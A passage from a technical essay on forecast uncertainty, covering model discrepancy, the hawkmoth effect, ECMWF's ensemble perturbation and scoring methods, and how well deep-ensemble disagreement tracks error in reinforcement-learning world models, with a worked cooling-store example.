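A policy needs good predictions more than it needs the true β, and the discrepancy term helps more with prediction. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) found that the method predicts more robustly than it estimates parameters. With measurements of the machine from x = 0 to 4, O'Hagan's predictions at x = 1.5 were sound and improved with more data. At x = 6, more data did not help, because none of it gave information about the discrepancy there. The straight line would be wrong at x = 6 even with the true β, predicting 3.9 when the real output is 3.0. The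 fitted value of 0.565 happens to give a closer prediction of 3.4.

Another of O'Hagan's examples shows how far extrapolation can go wrong. An object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium does. Its true peak is 12.2 degrees above its starting temperature, at time 2.2. A modeller who fitted a slightly wrong curve to 91 measurements from the first unit of time, all during the initial heating, would predict a peak of 19.4 degrees at time 5.0. Measurements spread from time 0.4 to 4 bring the predicted peak to 11.9 degrees, but they give an initial heating rate of 12.8, when the true rate is 10. A designer should therefore test the quantity the policy will use, in the range where the policy will use it.

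### Forecasts that no one can check in time

An audit needs observed outcomes, but some decisions are made long before any outcome can be observed. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) uses "model-land" to mean the imaginary world in which a simulation is perfect and the frequencies it produces are real probabilities. The task determines whether a modeller can find out how far model-land differs from reality.

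In a weather-like task, outcomes arrive often enough to test forecasts repeatedly. Forecasters predicting tomorrow's weather, for example, can measure how reliable their predictions are for each season and type of weather. In a climate-like task, no outcomes arrive before the decision must be made. Controlling a cooling plant from hour to hour is weather-like, while choosing a tank to last 30 years is closer to climate-like. A newly trained policy can make part of a weather-like task climate-like if it leads to situations that nobody has recorded.

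Thompson and Smith take their example of a weather-like task from the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities. After an alert, the network takes 72 hours to decide whether to release money and how to spend it. For a 2018 heatwave in Pakistan, forecasts were good enough to act on several days ahead. If the record shows that a forecast has no useful information at the required lead time, Thompson and Smith advise setting it aside and deciding on other grounds, even if it is the best available.

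Tasks like climate projection have to rely on expert judgement to estimate the model's error. The models behind an assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a 90% range for global average temperature in 2100. The IPCC judged that the real temperature had only about a two-in-three chance of falling inside that range, which raises the chance of an outcome outside it from 10% to about 33%. The IPCC's term was "likely", which it defines as a chance of at least 66%, so two-thirds is the cautious reading.

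Treating a normal distribution's 90% range as a two-thirds range multiplies its standard deviation by 1.7. Suppose the operator of the cooling store had to fill it for a new building with no record, using errors from an older building, and experts judged that the 90% range should likewise be read as a two-thirds range. The standard deviation would rise from 10 to 17 kWh, and the best fill from 120.8 to 129.8 kWh.

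Adjusting the model's range requires a judgement that may be wrong, but leaving the range unchanged is also a judgement. Thompson and Smith point out that taking a model's frequencies at face value amounts to judging its structure perfect. Past data can often show that the structure is imperfect, but they are much weaker evidence that the model is good enough, especially given the possibility of a "Big Surprise", their term for an event that the model cannot produce at all.

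### The hawkmoth dispute

Thompson and Smith are pessimistic about climate-like forecasts partly because of what they call the hawkmoth effect. In the butterfly effect, a tiny error in the starting point of a chaotic system grows until the forecast is useless. Forecasters can allow for this by running an ensemble from many plausible starting points. The hawkmoth effect comes instead from a small error in the structure of the model's equations, which can make even the ensemble's probabilities badly wrong.

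*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) demonstrated the effect with an imaginary fish pond. Let r be the fish population as a share of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that next week's value is 4r(1 − r). The true rule is 90% this formula and 10% a slightly different one, (16/5)(r − 2r³ + r⁴). The forecaster's rule and the true rule never differ by more than 0.005 in a single week.

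Frigg and colleagues started 1,024 points close to the true population and moved them forward under each rule. After two and four weeks the two sets of forecasts overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they were almost completely separate, so the forecaster gave high probabilities to populations that would not occur. The forecaster's rule roughly doubles small differences each week on average. An error of 0.005 in the first week can therefore grow to about 0.04 by the fourth and 0.64 by the eighth, which is more than half of r's range of 0 to 1.

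Across 2,048 random starts, the model's eight-week probabilities agreed with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as wrong as in the first example. At weeks 16 and 32 of the first example, the two sets of forecasts looked similar again because both had spread out towards the system's long-run average behaviour. The model's forecasts were then less misleading but much less informative.

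Even the four-week forecasts, which looked reasonable, lost money when used to set betting odds. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that set its odds from them and took bets from nine gamblers with no extra information. Each gambler bet a tenth of their money per round on outcomes whose forecast probability fell within a fixed band. After 2,500 rounds, seven had increased their money at least tenfold. When the researchers repeated the experiment from 2,048 starts with £1 million in the bank, every casino went bankrupt within 40 rounds. This is a harsh test because a casino must accept every bet at its stated odds, whereas the operator of a cooling store loses money only if the errors shift the 90th percentile.

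The fish pond proves that a small structural error can ruin a probability forecast, but how often this happens is disputed. Frigg and colleagues' general argument rests on structural stability. A system is structurally stable if any small enough change to its equations alters its trajectories only slightly, allowing for a small shift in their starting points. Stephen Smale proved in the 1960s that some systems have no structurally stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues infer that modellers should assume instability unless they can show otherwise, but they acknowledge knowing of no rigorous proof that instability makes forecast probabilities diverge.

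Thompson and Smith go further and write that a slightly wrong model loses its match with reality "with probability one". Smale's result does not support this as a general claim, because it is compatible with whole regions of structurally stable systems, where every small enough change preserves the match.

In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg ask whether model error destroys a forecast's skill faster than ordinary chaos does. They accept that it sometimes does, but argue that a lack of structural stability does not imply large errors, so modellers have to check case by case. Structural stability describes the whole pattern of trajectories over unlimited time, while a forecast only needs to be accurate up to a certain date. For example, a frictionless model of a pendulum is structurally unstable, because the pendulum swings forever in the model but even the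 slightest friction would eventually bring it to rest. The model may still predict the next few swings very well.

Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail and that structural error in an unstable model limits its probability forecasts in principle. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, notes that people sometimes use the term "hawkmoth effect" loosely, which makes the disagreement harder to pin down. A model with this limit can still forecast well for a week or a season, and neither side has a general theorem for when a particular model will fail.

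In a weather-like task, a designer can find that date by experiment. In an audit of the fish pond's one-week forecasts, the errors would be at most 0.005, and the model might well pass. It would soon fail an audit of its eight-week forecasts, because the population would repeatedly reach values to which the model had assigned almost no probability. Frigg and colleagues warn that forecasters usually cannot tell when their probabilities are misleading, though they allow that it may be possible in systems that keep returning to similar states. The warning applies most strongly to climate-like tasks, where no one can collect a record of eight-week forecasts and outcomes before having to act.

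## How weather centres make forecast spread match forecast error

Weather forecasters, like the forecaster of the fish pond, predict a chaotic system with slightly wrong equations. But they learn every day how wrong they were, and since the 1990s they have used that record to adjust how much uncertainty their forecasts express. They express this uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts of the same weather, each with a slightly different starting point or slightly different physics. The ensemble's spread is the standard deviation of these forecasts around their mean.

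An ensemble is reliable if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that rain falls on about 30% of the days when it forecasts a 30% chance. It is underdispersive, and so overconfident, if its spread is smaller than its error, and overdispersive if its spread is larger.

### Perturbing the starting state

No one can observe the whole atmosphere at once, so each forecast starts from an estimate that combines recent observations with an earlier short forecast. Small errors in this estimate grow. The first step in building an ensemble is therefore to start each member from a different but plausible state.

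ECMWF has long varied its ensemble members' starting states using singular vectors, the small changes that grow fastest over the next day or two. It also estimates the starting state many times with slightly altered observations and physics, and adds the differences between these estimates to the members' starting states. The estimates differ most where the starting state is least certain.

A simpler method takes the changes directly from documented errors. Leutbecher's *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems* compares an ensemble that used singular vectors with one whose members started from the best estimate plus a randomly chosen past error of a short-range forecast. The second ensemble did as well as the first or better, depending on the variable and region, even though the past errors were unrelated to the day's weather.

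Careless perturbations can produce physically impossible weather. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025) shows ensemble members that began with two centres for Tropical Cyclone Freddy in February 2023. ECMWF had been shifting every member so that their average matched its best estimate. The upgrade applies that shift only to large-scale features, so each member has a single centre.

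### Perturbing the physics

*Stochastic representations of model uncertainties at ECMWF* (Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues, 2016) explains that an ensemble with only perturbed starting states has too little spread, even if the perturbations match the real errors in the starting estimate exactly, because all its members share the same faulty model. Many of the faults lie in the parametrizations, which are formulas that estimate the combined effect of processes too small for the model's grid, such as clouds and turbulence. These formulas produce tendencies, the rates at which the processes change temperature, humidity and wind.

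In October 1998 ECMWF began to perturb these rates with a scheme now known as Stochastically Perturbed Parametrization Tendencies (SPPT). At each step, the model:

1. adds up the tendencies from all the parametrizations to get a total, p_D;
2. takes the current value of a random pattern, r, which varies smoothly over space and time;
3. replaces the total with p = (1 + μr) p_D.

If the parametrizations would warm the air by 2 degrees a day and μr is 0.5, the air in that ensemble member warms by 3 degrees a day instead. The factor μ lies between 0 and 1 and fades to 0 near the ground and in the stratosphere. The pattern r is the sum of three parts. The strongest has a standard deviation of 0.52 and varies over about 500 km and 6 hours. The second has a standard deviation of 0.18 and varies over 1,000 km and 3 days, and the third has a standard deviation of 0.06 and varies over 2,000 km and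 30 days.

SPPT takes little compute and it improved ECMWF's forecasts, but it assumes that the error is always proportional to the total tendency. Where heating from one process cancels cooling from another, the total is zero and so is the perturbation, even though both processes may be wrong. SPPT can strengthen or weaken the heating in a column of air but cannot move it higher or lower. It also changes the moisture in the air without changing the rain and evaporation at the surface, so water appears or disappears. In long climate runs, this raised the global mismatch between rain and evaporation from about 0.016 to 0.16 mm a day. ECMWF added a correction for the global total in November 2016, but local budgets still did not balance.

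Its successor, Stochastically Perturbed Parametrizations (SPP), perturbs quantities inside the formulas. *Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts by using SPP* (Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 of them, including the rate at which rising clouds draw in surrounding air and the speed at which rain and snow fall. Each has its own probability distribution and random pattern. The model then computes everything from the perturbed values, including the rain that reaches the ground, so water and energy balance about as well as in an unperturbed forecast. SPP replaced its predecessor on 12 November 2024, according to ECMWF (2025).

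The developers adjusted the 27 distributions over several rounds until the ensemble had about the right variance at every lead time. The distributions therefore reflect both expert knowledge of each process and the forecast record. Such adjustments require an exact definition of the right variance.

### The reliability condition

In a reliable ensemble, the real outcome behaves like one more member. Suppose that the M members and the outcome y are independent draws from one distribution with variance σ². The ensemble mean differs from the distribution's true mean with variance σ²/M, and y differs from it with variance σ². The two differences are independent, so their variances add:

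E[(ensemble mean − y)²] = σ² + σ²/M = ((M + 1)/M) σ².

The variance among the members, computed with M − 1 in the denominator, equals σ² on average. Averaged over many forecasts, then,

mean squared error of the ensemble mean = ((M + 1)/M) × mean ensemble variance.

The factor is 1.02 with 50 members, which makes little difference, but it rises to 1.125 with 8 members and 1.5 with 2. Averaging over many forecasts is necessary because the outcome of a single forecast cannot show whether its probabilities were right.

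The condition assumes that the forecast has no bias. In the cooling store example, the bias of 8 kWh and the scatter of 10 kWh give a typical total error of √(8² + 10²) = 12.8 kWh. If an operator left the bias in place and widened the spread to 12.8 kWh, the forecast would pass a test that didn't remove the bias before comparing spread with error. The fill would then be 116.4 kWh, and the store would run short on 20% of days.

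Now suppose the operator corrects the bias but states the wrong spread. The best fill is still the 90th percentile, and the true standard deviation is still 10 kWh.

| Stated deviation (kWh) | Fill (kWh) | Days short | Expected daily cost | Actual average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 114.4 | 26% | 9 | 22 |
| 10 | 120.8 | 10% | 18 | 18 |
| 20 | 133.6 | 0.5% | 35 | 26 |

Halving the spread leaves the store short on 26% of days instead of 10%, and the actual cost is two and a half times what the operator expected. Doubling the spread costs even more, because the operator pays for about 26 kWh of unused cooling on an average day. If shortages were much more expensive, halving the spread would cost more than doubling it.

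An ensemble can also meet the condition on average but fail it on particular days. Forecasters check for this by grouping their forecasts by spread and comparing spread with error in each group. Leutbecher did this for forecasts of the pressure pattern over the northern mid-latitudes in the winter of 2008–09. One and two days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble had too much variance when its spread was large and too little when its spread was small. A cooling store forecast that gave the same spread for hot days and mild ones could have a similar fault, hidden by the average.

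A reliable forecast isn't necessarily useful. A forecaster who issues the long-run distribution of demand every day is perfectly reliable but tells the operator nothing specific about tomorrow. In Leutbecher's comparison of four weather centres, the Canadian ensemble had the most reliable spread at short lead times, but its mean had the largest errors. ECMWF's ensemble had the best overall score.

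### Rank histograms and the continuous ranked probability score

A rank histogram tests more than the variance of the forecast distribution. For each past forecast, forecasters sort the ensemble members and record where the outcome falls among them. M members leave M + 1 possible places, and if the ensemble is reliable, the outcome lands in each equally often, so the histogram is flat. An underdispersive ensemble gives a U shape because too many outcomes fall outside the range of the members. An overdispersive one gives a hump, and a bias gives a slope. For a reliable nine-member ensemble of cooling demand, 20% of outcomes should fall outside the range. If the members had a standard deviation of 5 kWh when a reliable ensemble would have 10 kWh, about 48% would.

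The long-run distribution also produces a flat histogram, so forecasters need a score that rewards precision too. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and y is the outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x − y))² dx,

where H is 0 below the outcome and 1 above it. Lower is better, and for a forecast of a single value the score is the absolute error. The CRPS is a proper score, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true distribution.

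Suppose a shortage in the cooling store costs α per kWh and a surplus costs 1 − α, and the operator fills the store to the forecast percentile that is best for those costs. The CRPS is twice the resulting cost, averaged over all values of α from 0 to 1. A forecast with a lower CRPS is therefore cheaper on average across operators with different values of α, but not necessarily for an operator whose shortages cost nine times as much as surpluses.

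For normal distributions with the correct mean, Leutbecher gives the expected CRPS for any stated spread. If the true standard deviation is 10 kWh, the expected CRPS is 5.6 when the stated deviation is right, 6.1 when it is 5 and 6.6 when it is 20, so doubling the spread is penalised more than halving it. The opposite is true of the ignorance score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density given to the outcome. It rises by 0.81 when the spread is halved and by 0.32 when it is doubled. Forecasts tuned with the ignorance score will therefore tend to err towards too much spread, and tuning with the CRPS gives less protection against overconfidence.

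Errors in the observations complicate the tuning further. The switch to SPP increased the ensemble's spread in wind speed 10 metres above the ground by around 25% at a lead time of two days. ECMWF found this excessive and narrowed the perturbations near the surface in its next upgrade, introduced on 12 May 2026. According to Polichtchouk and colleagues, the change cut the spread by 15%, but the CRPS for wind and rain appeared to get worse by up to 3%.

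Much of that loss came from how the team checked the forecasts. A weather station measures the wind at one spot, while the model predicts an average over a grid box several kilometres wide, so station readings scatter more than that average. Once the team allowed for this, the wind scores before and after the change were nearly equal, and the apparent loss for rain halved. Meter error likewise adds a little scatter to the cooling store's record, so a spread tuned to the raw record is slightly too wide for real demand.

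### Experiments in a toy atmosphere

In real forecasts, errors in the starting state and errors in the model mix within hours. Researchers separate them in a toy atmosphere that Edward Lorenz proposed in 1996. Eight slow variables, X₁ to X₈, sit in a ring like large weather systems around a circle of latitude, and each interacts with 32 fast variables that stand for small processes such as convection. One unit of time corresponds to about five days. The full system serves as reality. The forecast model contains only the slow variables:

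dXₖ/dt = −Xₖ₋₁(Xₖ₋₂ − Xₖ₊₁) − Xₖ + F − U(Xₖ).

F is a constant forcing, set to 20, and U is a parametrization that replaces the fast variables. The simplest choice for U is a cubic curve fitted to data from the full system. But the same value of X can occur with many states of the fast variables, so their true effect scatters widely around the curve.

Arnold, Moroz and Palmer, in *Stochastic Parametrisations and Model Uncertainty in the Lorenz ’96 System*, removed all error in the starting state. They ran 40-member ensembles from 300 exact starting points, so that any spread had to come from the treatment of the model's error. Their main remedy added noise to the curve:

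e(t) = φ e(t − Δt) + σ √(1 − φ²) z(t),

where z is a fresh random number at every step, σ sets the size of the noise and φ its persistence. They measured both from the record of how the full system departed from the curve. In the two versions of the system that they tested, φ was 0.986 and 0.993 per step of about 36 minutes, so the noise took roughly two to four days to fade.

In three-day forecasts, every kind of noise improved on the plain curve. Persistent noise did significantly better than noise drawn afresh at each step, and it brought the spread closer to the error. The result held over a wide range of values of σ and φ, which is encouraging when they must be estimated from a short record.

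The same team tried giving each ensemble member a different curve. They fitted curves to separate stretches of about 15 days, measured how much the four coefficients varied, and built 40 combinations of low, middle and high values. These ensembles were less skilful and less reliable than those with persistent noise, and scaling the variations up or down didn't solve the problem. In one version of the system, large variations gave too much spread where errors were large and too little where errors were small.

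In *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*, Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026) restored the errors in the starting state and measured how much spread came from each source. They took 300 exact starting points, perturbed each one 20 times by 5% of the system's normal variability, and ran every perturbed state 20 times with different random numbers, for a total of 120,000 runs. They then split the variance into parts due to the starting states, the model's randomness and the interaction between the two.

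Their comparison included a Bayesian version of the cubic curve, with coefficients drawn from the posterior for each run, and a neural network that learned the whole distribution of small-scale effects for each large-scale state. The table shows errors and correlations at day 25 and compares spread with error at day 10.

| Treatment of the small scales | Error of ensemble mean | Correlation with true pattern | Spread compared with error |
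|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic curve | 5.30 | 0.19 | Much too small |
| Cubic curve with Bayesian coefficients | 5.29 | 0.19 | Much too small |
| Cubic curve with persistent noise | 4.83 | 0.31 | Closest match |
| Neural network with persistent noise | 4.69 | 0.38 | Fairly close |

Always predicting the long-run average would give an error of about 5.07, and by day 25 the first two ensembles did worse than that. The Bayesian version barely differed from the plain curve because, with so much data, its posterior over the coefficients was extremely narrow, and random draws from it produced nearly identical curves. The forecast left out the large scatter around the curve. Coefficient uncertainty added almost no spread for about the first 15 days, after which chaos amplified the tiny differences.

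Making the noise persistent mattered more for reliability than for accuracy. Without persistence, the neural network's error at day 25 was still 4.69, but its spread matched its error less well. Noise that changes at every step largely cancels out, while persistent noise pushes a member in one direction long enough to separate it from the others. Even the best ensembles became more underdispersive between day 5 and day 10. Kühbacher and colleagues caution that the numbers may not carry over to real weather models, because the toy system is small and its statistics are close to normal.

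### Combining several models

Forecasters can also pool ensembles from different models, which can represent differences in structure that varying the parameters of one model cannot. But modellers share methods and assumptions, so their models share errors. Arnold and colleagues note that multi-model ensembles usually beat their best single member, but their spread is still too small because the effective number of independent models is much smaller than the number in the pool.

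Leutbecher found the opposite when he combined the ensembles of four weather centres: the pool's spread was markedly larger than its error for about the first five days. A small calculation shows how both results can be right. Suppose two forecasts of cooling demand each have a typical error of 10 kWh and a spread that matches it. If their errors are independent, averaging the forecasts cuts the error to 7.1 kWh, but the disagreement between them raises the pooled spread to 12.2 kWh. If their errors are identical, both the error and the pooled spread stay at 10 kWh. If each forecast's spread is too narrow to begin with and the errors are mostly shared, the pooled spread is too narrow as well. Forecasters therefore still need to compare spread with error after pooling.

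### Correcting the finished forecast

Statistical post-processing corrects an ensemble after the model has run. In a widely used method that Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues published in 2005, the corrected forecast is a normal distribution with

mean = a + b × (ensemble mean),
variance = c + d × (ensemble variance).

The forecaster chooses a, b, c and d to give the lowest average CRPS over past forecasts. Suppose the operator of the cooling store receives an ensemble whose mean is 8 kWh too low and whose spread is half what it should be. The fit would give a = 8 and b = 1. If errors had a standard deviation of 6 kWh on days with a spread of 3 kWh, and 14 kWh on days with a spread of 7 kWh, the fit would give c = 0 and d = 4. If errors were equally large whatever the spread, the fit would give d = 0, and the corrected forecast would use a constant spread taken from the record.

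That constant is hard to beat at short lead times. Leutbecher compared ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of winds over the northern mid-latitudes with a normal distribution centred on the ensemble mean, whose fixed width came from past errors. Judged by the CRPS, the ensemble with its own daily spread was as good two days ahead as a fixed-width forecast issued 1.5 hours later, and five days ahead the gain was 4 hours. Compared with a fixed distribution around a single unperturbed forecast, the gain at five days was 21 hours, so most of the ensemble's advantage came from averaging its members rather than from varying the spread from day to day. By the ignorance score, the daily spread gained about 11 hours over the fixed width at five days, but it did worse than the fixed width over the first two days.

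Post-processing needs errors from the current version of the model. After an upgrade, weather centres get them by running the new version on past dates to produce reforecasts. For each start date in his study, Leutbecher could use 162 reforecasts, covering nine weeks around that date in each of 18 earlier years. Someone with a simulator and a log of past inputs can do the same after each change to the simulator.

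Correcting each quantity separately can distort the relations between them. A forecast may be reliable for Monday's demand and for Tuesday's but not for their total, which matters to a policy that plans over several days. A common remedy is to assign each day's corrected values to the ensemble members in the same rank order as their raw values, so that a member with high demand on both days still has it after correction.

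### Learned ensembles

Machine-learned weather models need a source of spread too. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is a single smooth forecast. Google DeepMind's GenCast instead uses diffusion, in which the network gradually turns random noise into a plausible next state of the weather, so different noise produces a different ensemble member.

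ECMWF trains its learned ensemble on the CRPS itself, with the method of *AIFS-CRPS* (2024). For an ensemble, the score takes the form

CRPS = average distance from the members to the outcome − ½ × average distance between members.

The first term rewards members for being close to the outcome, and the second rewards them for differing from each other. The usual formula favours too little spread when the ensemble is small, because the average distance between members includes each member's zero distance from itself. With two normally distributed members and a correct mean, the expected score is best when the spread is only 38% of what it should be. With eight members, the figure is 79%.

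A "fair" version of the score leaves out those zeros, but if every member except one matches the outcome exactly, the last can take any value without worsening the score. *AIFS-CRPS* therefore uses an "almost fair" score, which mixes in a little of the ordinary version. The trained model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times in the medium range. Google's later WeatherNext 2 also trains on the CRPS and makes members differ by feeding random numbers into the network's internal layers.

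Training on a proper score doesn't guarantee reliability on new forecasts. ECMWF lists a spread that is too wide on average among the faults of AIFS ENS. *DIAL* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that FourCastNet 3, another learned ensemble, was overconfident about large weather patterns and underconfident about the smallest. For several wind variables, it switched between overconfidence and underconfidence as lead time changed. These opposite faults would cancel in an overall average. Two other learned models also had gaps between spread and error, in different places.

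DIAL corrects the spread while the forecast runs, without changing the weather model, FourCastNet 3. The model adds noise from eight sources every six hours, and DIAL adjusts the strength and persistence of each. One network predicts from recent weather which variables and scales will need more or less spread. A second uses an extra forecast, run alongside the ensemble, to estimate how changing the noise now would affect accuracy and reliability later. A limit on the total change keeps the noise close to what was used in training.

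Wang and colleagues trained the system on forecasts from 2017 to 2020 and tested it on 60 start dates in 2022, with 30 members and lead times up to seven days. They compared it with three kinds of post-processing. The last column of the table shows their reliability measure converted to a typical percentage gap between spread and error.

| Method | Improvement in CRPS | Typical gap between spread and error |
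|---|---|---|
| Unmodified FourCastNet 3 | – | 24% |
| Rescaling the spread | 3.2% | 17% |
| PoET, a network that adjusts the members | 5.5% | 13% |
| A generative network that draws new members | 6.3% | 12% |
| DIAL | 8.3% | 9% |

Post-processing thus achieved most of the gain, and the generative network reduced the error of the ensemble mean slightly more than DIAL did. DIAL beat the best rival method that also adjusts the noise by 1.6% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 3.1%). When the team removed the requirement that spread match error, the CRPS improved a little further, but the ensemble failed their reliability test. A designer who wants trustworthy probabilities should therefore check reliability separately, even after choosing a model by a proper score.

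### How much checking the method needs

All of this depends on comparing forecasts with outcomes often. A standard deviation estimated from n independent days has a relative uncertainty of about 1/√(2n), which is 14% after 25 days and 7% after 100. For the cooling store, 100 days would give an estimated scatter of 10 ± 0.7 kWh, and that uncertainty would shift the fill by up to about 0.9 kWh. Checking the spread separately for each kind of day takes far more data, because an estimate from only five days would be uncertain by about 30%. Weather centres can make such checks because they forecast every day for thousands of places.

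The errors must also stay fairly stable between the recorded period and the period of use. Seasons and model upgrades change them, but forecasters can anticipate both and run reforecasts. A learned policy can change them much more, because a robot with a new policy may reach states missing from the old record. A spread tuned on that record could then be too small, and the engineers would not find out until they had run the new policy and recorded the new errors.

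## What disagreement among learned models measures and misses

Engineers in reinforcement learning usually estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks on the same data and treating the differences between their predictions as a sign of how wrong those predictions might be. They usually don't check these differences against past errors, as weather centres do when they adjust an ensemble's spread to match their past forecast errors.

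### Deep ensembles

Researchers call such a set of networks a deep ensemble. According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), its members have the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, which set each network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents ensembles as a common way to estimate the uncertainty of a world model. If member m predicts f_m(s, a) for state s and action a, the ensemble's prediction is the mean over all M members,

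μ(s, a) = (1/M) Σ f_m(s, a),

and its disagreement is their standard deviation around that mean,

u(s, a) = √[(1/M) Σ (f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a))²].

The models in an ensemble make similar predictions where data are plentiful, because they all have to fit the same outcomes. Without data to fit, their predictions depend on their starting weights and tend to differ. Engineers use this disagreement, u, to penalise the policy's reward or to decide when to stop an imagined run.

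Suppose the operator of the cooling store has always filled it to 100 kWh and logged only the cooling delivered. Demand averages 108 kWh, but the logged values average 98.8 kWh because the store cannot deliver more than 100. Five networks trained on this log might predict 98.5, 98.7, 98.8, 98.9 and 99.1 kWh. Their mean is 98.8 kWh, and their disagreement u is √(0.20/5) = 0.2 kWh. All five predictions are about 9 kWh too low, which is roughly 46 times u.

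The disagreement u misses any bias that all members share. Each member's prediction is the truth plus the shared bias b plus its own error e_m. Subtracting the ensemble mean removes both the truth and b, so u depends only on the members' own errors. If those errors are independent with mean zero and variance s², the expected squared error of the mean of M members is b² + s²/M, so adding members reduces only the second term.

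### Where shared bias comes from

The bias in the example above comes from the data, but bias can also come from the inputs. Even with full measurements of demand, networks that receive no temperature reading will all learn the forecast's overall average miss of 8 kWh. On hot days, when the average miss is 20 kWh, their predictions will be 12 kWh too low.

Networks can also share a bias because they are too small. In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) fitted ensembles with three different network sizes to 5,000 points on the curve y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x). The largest networks fitted the curve well, and their disagreement was large only outside the range of the data. The smaller ones could not follow the curve everywhere, and their disagreement did not show where they were wrong. A network that also predicted its own variance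 did show this, because predicting a large variance where it fits badly lowers its loss.

That remedy depends on the training loss. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) examined the released code of RWM-U, a learned world model for a four-legged robot. Each of its networks predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the loss is the squared error of a random sample from that distribution. For an outcome y, the expected loss is (μ − y)² + σ², which is lowest when σ is zero, so all the networks learn to understate the noise. On synthetic data, the predicted σ was 22 times too small, while the standard likelihood loss gave a σ within about 2% of the true value.

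Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that a deep ensemble captures only the uncertainty due to randomness in training. It omits systematic bias and the variation that would come from drawing a different dataset. They compared a ten-member ensemble with networks trained on 20 fresh datasets, using ten seeds for each, and found that the ensemble understated the variance. Where the true curve was hard to fit and the data had almost no noise, the ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also included its systematic error. Bootstrapping, which trains the members on resampled versions of one dataset, still left the total too low.

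Jiménez and colleagues treat this misattribution as a fault, but Abbas and colleagues used it to detect poor fits. The label doesn't matter to a policy that needs only the total size of the error. But an engineer who believes the label "aleatoric" may give up on an error that a larger network would remove.

Members of a weather ensemble also share a faulty model, but forecasters tune the ensemble's spread to past errors, so it reflects the size of the shared faults even when nobody knows their cause. The spread among networks trained from different random seeds is not tuned this way. A forecaster who compared the networks' spread of 0.2 kWh with their errors of 9 kWh would see the mismatch, but would need measurements of total demand to do so, because the five networks would look unbiased when judged against the operator's original log.

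### How well disagreement tracks error

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared several measures of uncertainty with learned models' true errors on two simulated robots, a running HalfCheetah and a one-legged Hopper. They first tested the models on data that other policies had collected. They then trained policies inside the models with no penalty for uncertainty, selected the five whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed their actions in the real simulator.

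The table gives rank correlations, which equal 1 when a measure puts the errors in the right order and 0 when it gives no information about the order. The standard deviation in the last column combines disagreement with the noise each member predicts.

| Test | Largest difference between two members | Ensemble standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, other policies' data | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Hopper, other policies' data | 0.77 | 0.79 |
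| HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Hopper, exploiting policies | 0.75 | 0.79 |

On HalfCheetah, both measures worked less well on policies that exploited the model, which are the ones an engineer most needs to catch. The standard deviation was better at identifying the largest errors than the points furthest from the training data. Networks sometimes predict unfamiliar situations correctly, so low disagreement there can be justified.

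Singh found that disagreement ranked errors even better in RWM-U, with a correlation of 0.90 over 100-step predictions, but the disagreement was far too small. If errors were normal and the spread were right, 68% of outcomes would fall within one standard deviation of the prediction, but only 16% did for one-step predictions and 4.6% over 100 steps. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps.

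Part of the problem was RWM-U's design. Its five members share 89% of their parameters, and the code feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to every member at each step, which stops their differences from accumulating. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. In further tests, separately trained members came closer to the target but still fell short. These results all come from one robot with one gait, and Singh did not train a policy to see how the errors would affect its performance.

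Separate training does not guarantee different predictions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained networks for graph-structured data converged to very similar functions. Their predictions remained similar when the inputs changed and errors grew.

In world models that learn from images, disagreement can fall as the error rises. These models usually compress each image into a latent state, which is a short list of numbers, and predict how that state changes. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the kind of latent model used in the Dreamer family of agents. When the model started from unfamiliar states, its imagined runs tended to drift back towards states common in the training data. The ensemble members agreed there, although the real system would have gone elsewhere. If the familiar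 states were also rewarding, the model overestimated the return. Disagreement was still a good measure of uncertainty for a single step. In a comparison model that predicted joint positions and speeds directly, the runs became unstable and disagreement stayed high.

How well disagreement tracks error also depends on the actions. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five predictors trained from different seeds on a simulated cheetah. Their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with error when the actions came from a policy for the task, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. Disagreement could therefore fail to warn an agent of model errors while it explores new behaviour, when it needs that warning.

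Even an accurate estimate of prediction error may be a poor guide to danger. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot moving among obstacles it could partly observe. Model disagreement had a correlation of only 0.11 with collisions. Penalising it raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%, because the penalty steered the robot towards predictable places, some of them close to obstacles. A small network trained on past collisions cut the rate to 14%. Wang limits the finding to partly observed tasks with abrupt costs, and expects disagreement to work better where the agent observes everything and the dynamics are smooth.

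### Training a video model to state its confidence

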